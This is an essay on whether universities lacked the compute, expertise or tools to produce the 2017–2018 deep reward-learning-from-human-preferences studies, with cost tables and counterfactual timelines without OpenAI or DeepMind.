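| The 342 main runs, 2018 preference study | 0.47 | 3,700 |
| Google's neural architecture search, 2016 | 22–31 | 56–79 |

AlphaGo Zero therefore used one million to ten million times as much compute as a single preference run. All the Atari experiments in the 2017 study together used about half as much compute as training one Transformer. OpenAI lists the Transformer among important results that needed only modest compute.

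These ratios depend on how one counts. When a paper gives too little detail to count operations, OpenAI multiplies the GPU time by a third of the GPU's peak speed. For a day on one of the K80's two GPUs, this gives 0.0014 petaflop/s-days, about six times the figure in the table, because the real run left the GPU mostly idle. Even by this count, AlphaGo Zero used more than a million times as much compute. The AlphaGo Zero figure is also rough. In a comment on the forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a reader estimates 2 × 10²³ operations for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, and about the same for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's numbers imply a similar figure for AlphaGo Zero, 1.5 × 10²³.

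The comparison shows that the preference teams did not need the thousands of chips that set their employers apart, but it doesn't show that universities could afford the work. The 2018 study cost around $100,000, which was probably a tiny part of the company's budget but more than a university group had. Carey (2018) makes clear in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the 300,000-fold increase describes the largest experiment at each date, so it is no guide to ordinary research.

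Universities can still afford Atari research, even if they lack the compute to train the largest language models, so a shortage now doesn't show that they lacked the compute for Atari experiments in 2017. *JAXtari* (2026) reports about 500 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100s for a whole study, including unreported development runs, which would cost about $1,500 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still warns that the computing for reinforcement learning can be prohibitive, but this is true only of some problems.

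### Too many runs?

Universities were much more plausibly held back by the number of runs they needed than by the compute each run took. *MinAtar* (2019) introduced miniature Atari games partly to make many runs practical. One of its agents needed about 8 milliseconds per frame on a single CPU, so a run of 5 million frames took 11 hours. At that speed, *MinAtar* could use 30 seeds for each combination of agent and game, many more than was usual on the full games.

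A study can be expensive even if each run is cheap. Mnih and colleagues trained A3C on one machine, but to show that their four algorithms were robust, they trained each on five games with 50 pairs of learning rate and starting point, for a total of 1,000 runs. If each run took a day, the total cost would have been about $18,000 at Google's list price for 16 CPUs. They also tuned A3C's settings on six games before testing it on 57. All six (BeamRider, Breakout, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders) are in the 2017 preference study. The preference team therefore benefited from a search that DeepMind had paid for, but anyone else who read the paper could use the results too.

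However, a university group with less compute could have published a smaller study, so a shortage of machines doesn't explain why none did. The Oxford-led team that trained a network to block catastrophic actions used three Atari games, and the Deep TAMER team used only one. If computing for seeds and ablations had been the main obstacle, we would expect earlier university papers that trained a reward model on clip comparisons in one or two games, with perhaps three seeds. The academic work that Christiano's team cites as its precursors used small tasks and hand-coded features instead.

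### Expertise and engineers

Deep reinforcement learning was hard to get right, even with published algorithms. The McGill team ran three implementations of TRPO, the algorithm behind the 2017 robot results, on the HalfCheetah robot with the same settings. The average final scores were 1,939 for the original code, 834 for an academic library called rllab and 205 for OpenAI's Baselines. A researcher using one of the lower-scoring versions could have wrongly concluded that a good idea did not work.

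Random variation between runs made matters worse. The team trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that, under a standard test, the probability of such a gap arising by chance was 0.0016. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found the same problem for TRPO and another algorithm, and mentions that several code libraries included tools for finding the seed that gave the best results.

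The McGill experiments also show why it mattered that the preference teams kept rescaling their predicted rewards. Multiplying all rewards by a constant could determine whether an agent learned anything, and the effect differed between tasks.

Published papers often left out important details. Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Cleanba*, note that most of the best-known systems for reinforcement learning on many processors were not fully open-source. When they delayed each policy update by one second in an open-source copy of DeepMind's IMPALA system, leaving every setting unchanged, the learning curves over ten seeds were clearly different. The asynchronous programs of the 2017 preference system may have been similarly sensitive to timing, which a newcomer would have found hard to diagnose.

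This is good evidence that expertise was scarce, but universities had some too. TRPO came from Berkeley, although its first author, John Schulman, was at OpenAI by 2017. Clemente was still a student when he wrote a faster Atari agent than the one in the preference study. University experts mostly worked on better algorithms, while the people who studied human preferences mostly worked with small models. A preference-learning group would have had to recruit experts in reinforcement learning or spend many months learning it, as the independent reproduction in 2018 suggests.

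The lack of research engineers at universities probably explains less. Engineers made DeepMind's work faster, but the code specific to the 2017 method was short, and one person reproduced part of the work in his spare time. A university project without engineers would have been slower but still possible.

### Other methods and other goals

Many academic preference researchers had good reasons not to use a deep network. They were trying to improve methods for choosing the most informative question, and these methods worked for a handful of weights but not for tens of thousands. Moving to deep networks would have meant giving those methods up.

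Later research supports this explanation. Bıyık and Sadigh at Stanford still used linear rewards in 2018, a year after the company paper had shown an alternative. They could have rented the same machines for $25 a day, but a method that needed thousands of answers per task would have defeated their purpose. Other groups wanted to train physical robots, and such long runs were impractical on those.

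The explanation does not cover Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel's group at Berkeley, which had already used neural networks to learn rewards from demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues cite the group's 2016 paper and describe their own work as part of a recent trend towards learning rewards with large networks. The Berkeley group had the skill, the equipment and an interest in learned rewards, so it might well have tried comparisons next.

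The company researchers also had a motive that was rare at the time. Their paper presents learned rewards as a way to tell powerful systems what people want, and cites books and articles about the dangers of getting this wrong. For that purpose, they had to show that the method worked on difficult tasks with modern algorithms, whereas a robotics group could be satisfied with one useful robot.

### A short window

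The tools were also new. The 2017 study used TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks, and OpenAI Gym, which gives Atari games and simulated robots a common interface. The papers describing them date from March and June 2016. The A3C algorithm appeared in February 2016. The preference team chose this type of algorithm because it copes better with a reward that changes during training, and no earlier algorithm of this type was comparably fast on Atari.

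Tools alone are a weak explanation, because researchers could run Atari games from 2012 and could have written their own interface. Still, the tools and A3C together made the experiment much easier, and the preference paper came only 16 months after A3C. The Deep TAMER and Oxford teams were also combining deep networks with human feedback around then. When a few teams are close to an idea that has just become practical, a small head start decides who publishes first. OpenAI and DeepMind already had the right people working together, which probably mattered more than their computers.

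### Does a low price per run hide the value of a cluster?

A sceptic could accept all these prices and still argue that limited compute held universities back by slowing their research. Researchers learn by trying things, and a team with a large cluster can find out in a day what takes a team with one machine a month. Stooke and Abbeel call the time it takes to get an experiment's results a "key limiting factor" in the field.

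Suppose a team wants to test 20 ideas one after another, each on seven games with three seeds. Each test takes 21 runs, and each run takes a day.

| | One machine | 21 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time per idea | 21 days | 1 day |
| Time for 20 ideas | 420 days | 20 days |
| Cost at $25 per machine-day | $10,500 | $10,500 |

The faster schedule takes far less time but costs the same. Anyone who could spend $10,500 on cloud machines could use it, subject to Google's limits on how many GPUs a new customer could rent. The objection therefore applies most strongly to groups that relied on their own hardware, as many did.

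Having a cluster also changes which ideas people try. In this example each test costs $525. A university researcher has to pay that from a grant, while a company researcher may pay nothing and can test an idea that will probably fail. This may have helped the 2017 team, which improved its method through early experiments.

The objection is weaker when each run is slow, because extra machines do little to shorten a single run unless the algorithm can use them. Stooke and Abbeel found that eight GPUs trained A2C more than six times as fast as one. For their version of Rainbow, a close relative of the 2018 preference agent, eight GPUs only reduced the time from 14.1 hours to 6.4. Runs in the 2018 preference study took ten days, so a series of experiments in which each depended on the last was slow for DeepMind too. The cluster did let the team run many games, label schedules and seeds at once.

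Better software would have helped a university more. With faster code that took 14.1 hours per run, the policy training for all 342 main runs would take 201 days on one P100, or 25 days on a server with eight. Training the reward model would add perhaps eight hours to each run if the GPU managed two trillion operations a second, bringing the total on the server to about 39 days. At $6,000 per P100, the server's GPUs would cost $48,000. But the faster code only appeared in March 2018, when the preference team had probably already begun its experiments, and nobody had tested it with demonstrations or a changing reward.

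### If DeepMind had stayed out

If DeepMind had still published its algorithms but taken no part in preference learning, and OpenAI had gone ahead, the central result of 2017 would probably still have appeared, perhaps a few months later. OpenAI's researchers seem to have built and run the labelling system, the simulated robots were cheap to train, and the computing for the whole study cost roughly $5,000 on machines that anyone could rent. The robot results and the backflip seem the most likely to have appeared without DeepMind.

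The Atari half is less certain. DeepMind's three authors may have done much of that work, though this is only a guess. If they did, the team might have tested fewer games without them. Christiano and colleagues thank both organisations for encouraging the collaboration, but they might have done so out of politeness whoever did the Atari work.

The 2018 study would have lost much more without DeepMind, which contributed its main additions. OpenAI could have built its own version of DQfD, since the paper was public and new recordings would have been cheap. It might also have combined demonstrations with a different algorithm. Either way, the result for Montezuma's Revenge would probably have come later, and the detailed curves comparing labels with demonstrations might never have appeared. The warning about frozen reward models depended less on DeepMind, since the 2017 ablations and the Oxford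 team's work had already provided some evidence for it.

### If neither laboratory had taken part

Without either company, a university would probably have trained a deep reward model on comparisons within one to three years of 2017. It could have taken only a year if a group like the ones at Berkeley or Oxford, which already had most of the skills, had turned to the problem soon. It could have taken three because debugging would have taken months and there might have been no group that made the problem a priority. The first paper would likely have covered a few games or robots, used its authors as labellers, and included few ablations, so later groups would have taken longer to learn which parts of the method they could leave out.

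The evidence for this is weak because the closest university teams, the Oxford group and the Deep TAMER team, already knew of the companies' work. If OpenAI had not existed, academic groups would also have lacked Gym and Baselines. They could have used rllab and the Arcade Learning Environment instead, but the delay would have been longer.

A university could have shown the 2018 study's finding that demonstrations help an agent otherwise stuck in Montezuma's Revenge with about a dozen runs. It would have struggled to run the full grid until faster agents became available, so it would most likely have left out the comparison of labels with demonstrations. The T-REX project at Austin learned rewards from ranked recordings with a single GPU in 2019, but it built on the company studies, so it is weak evidence of how fast a university could have moved without them.
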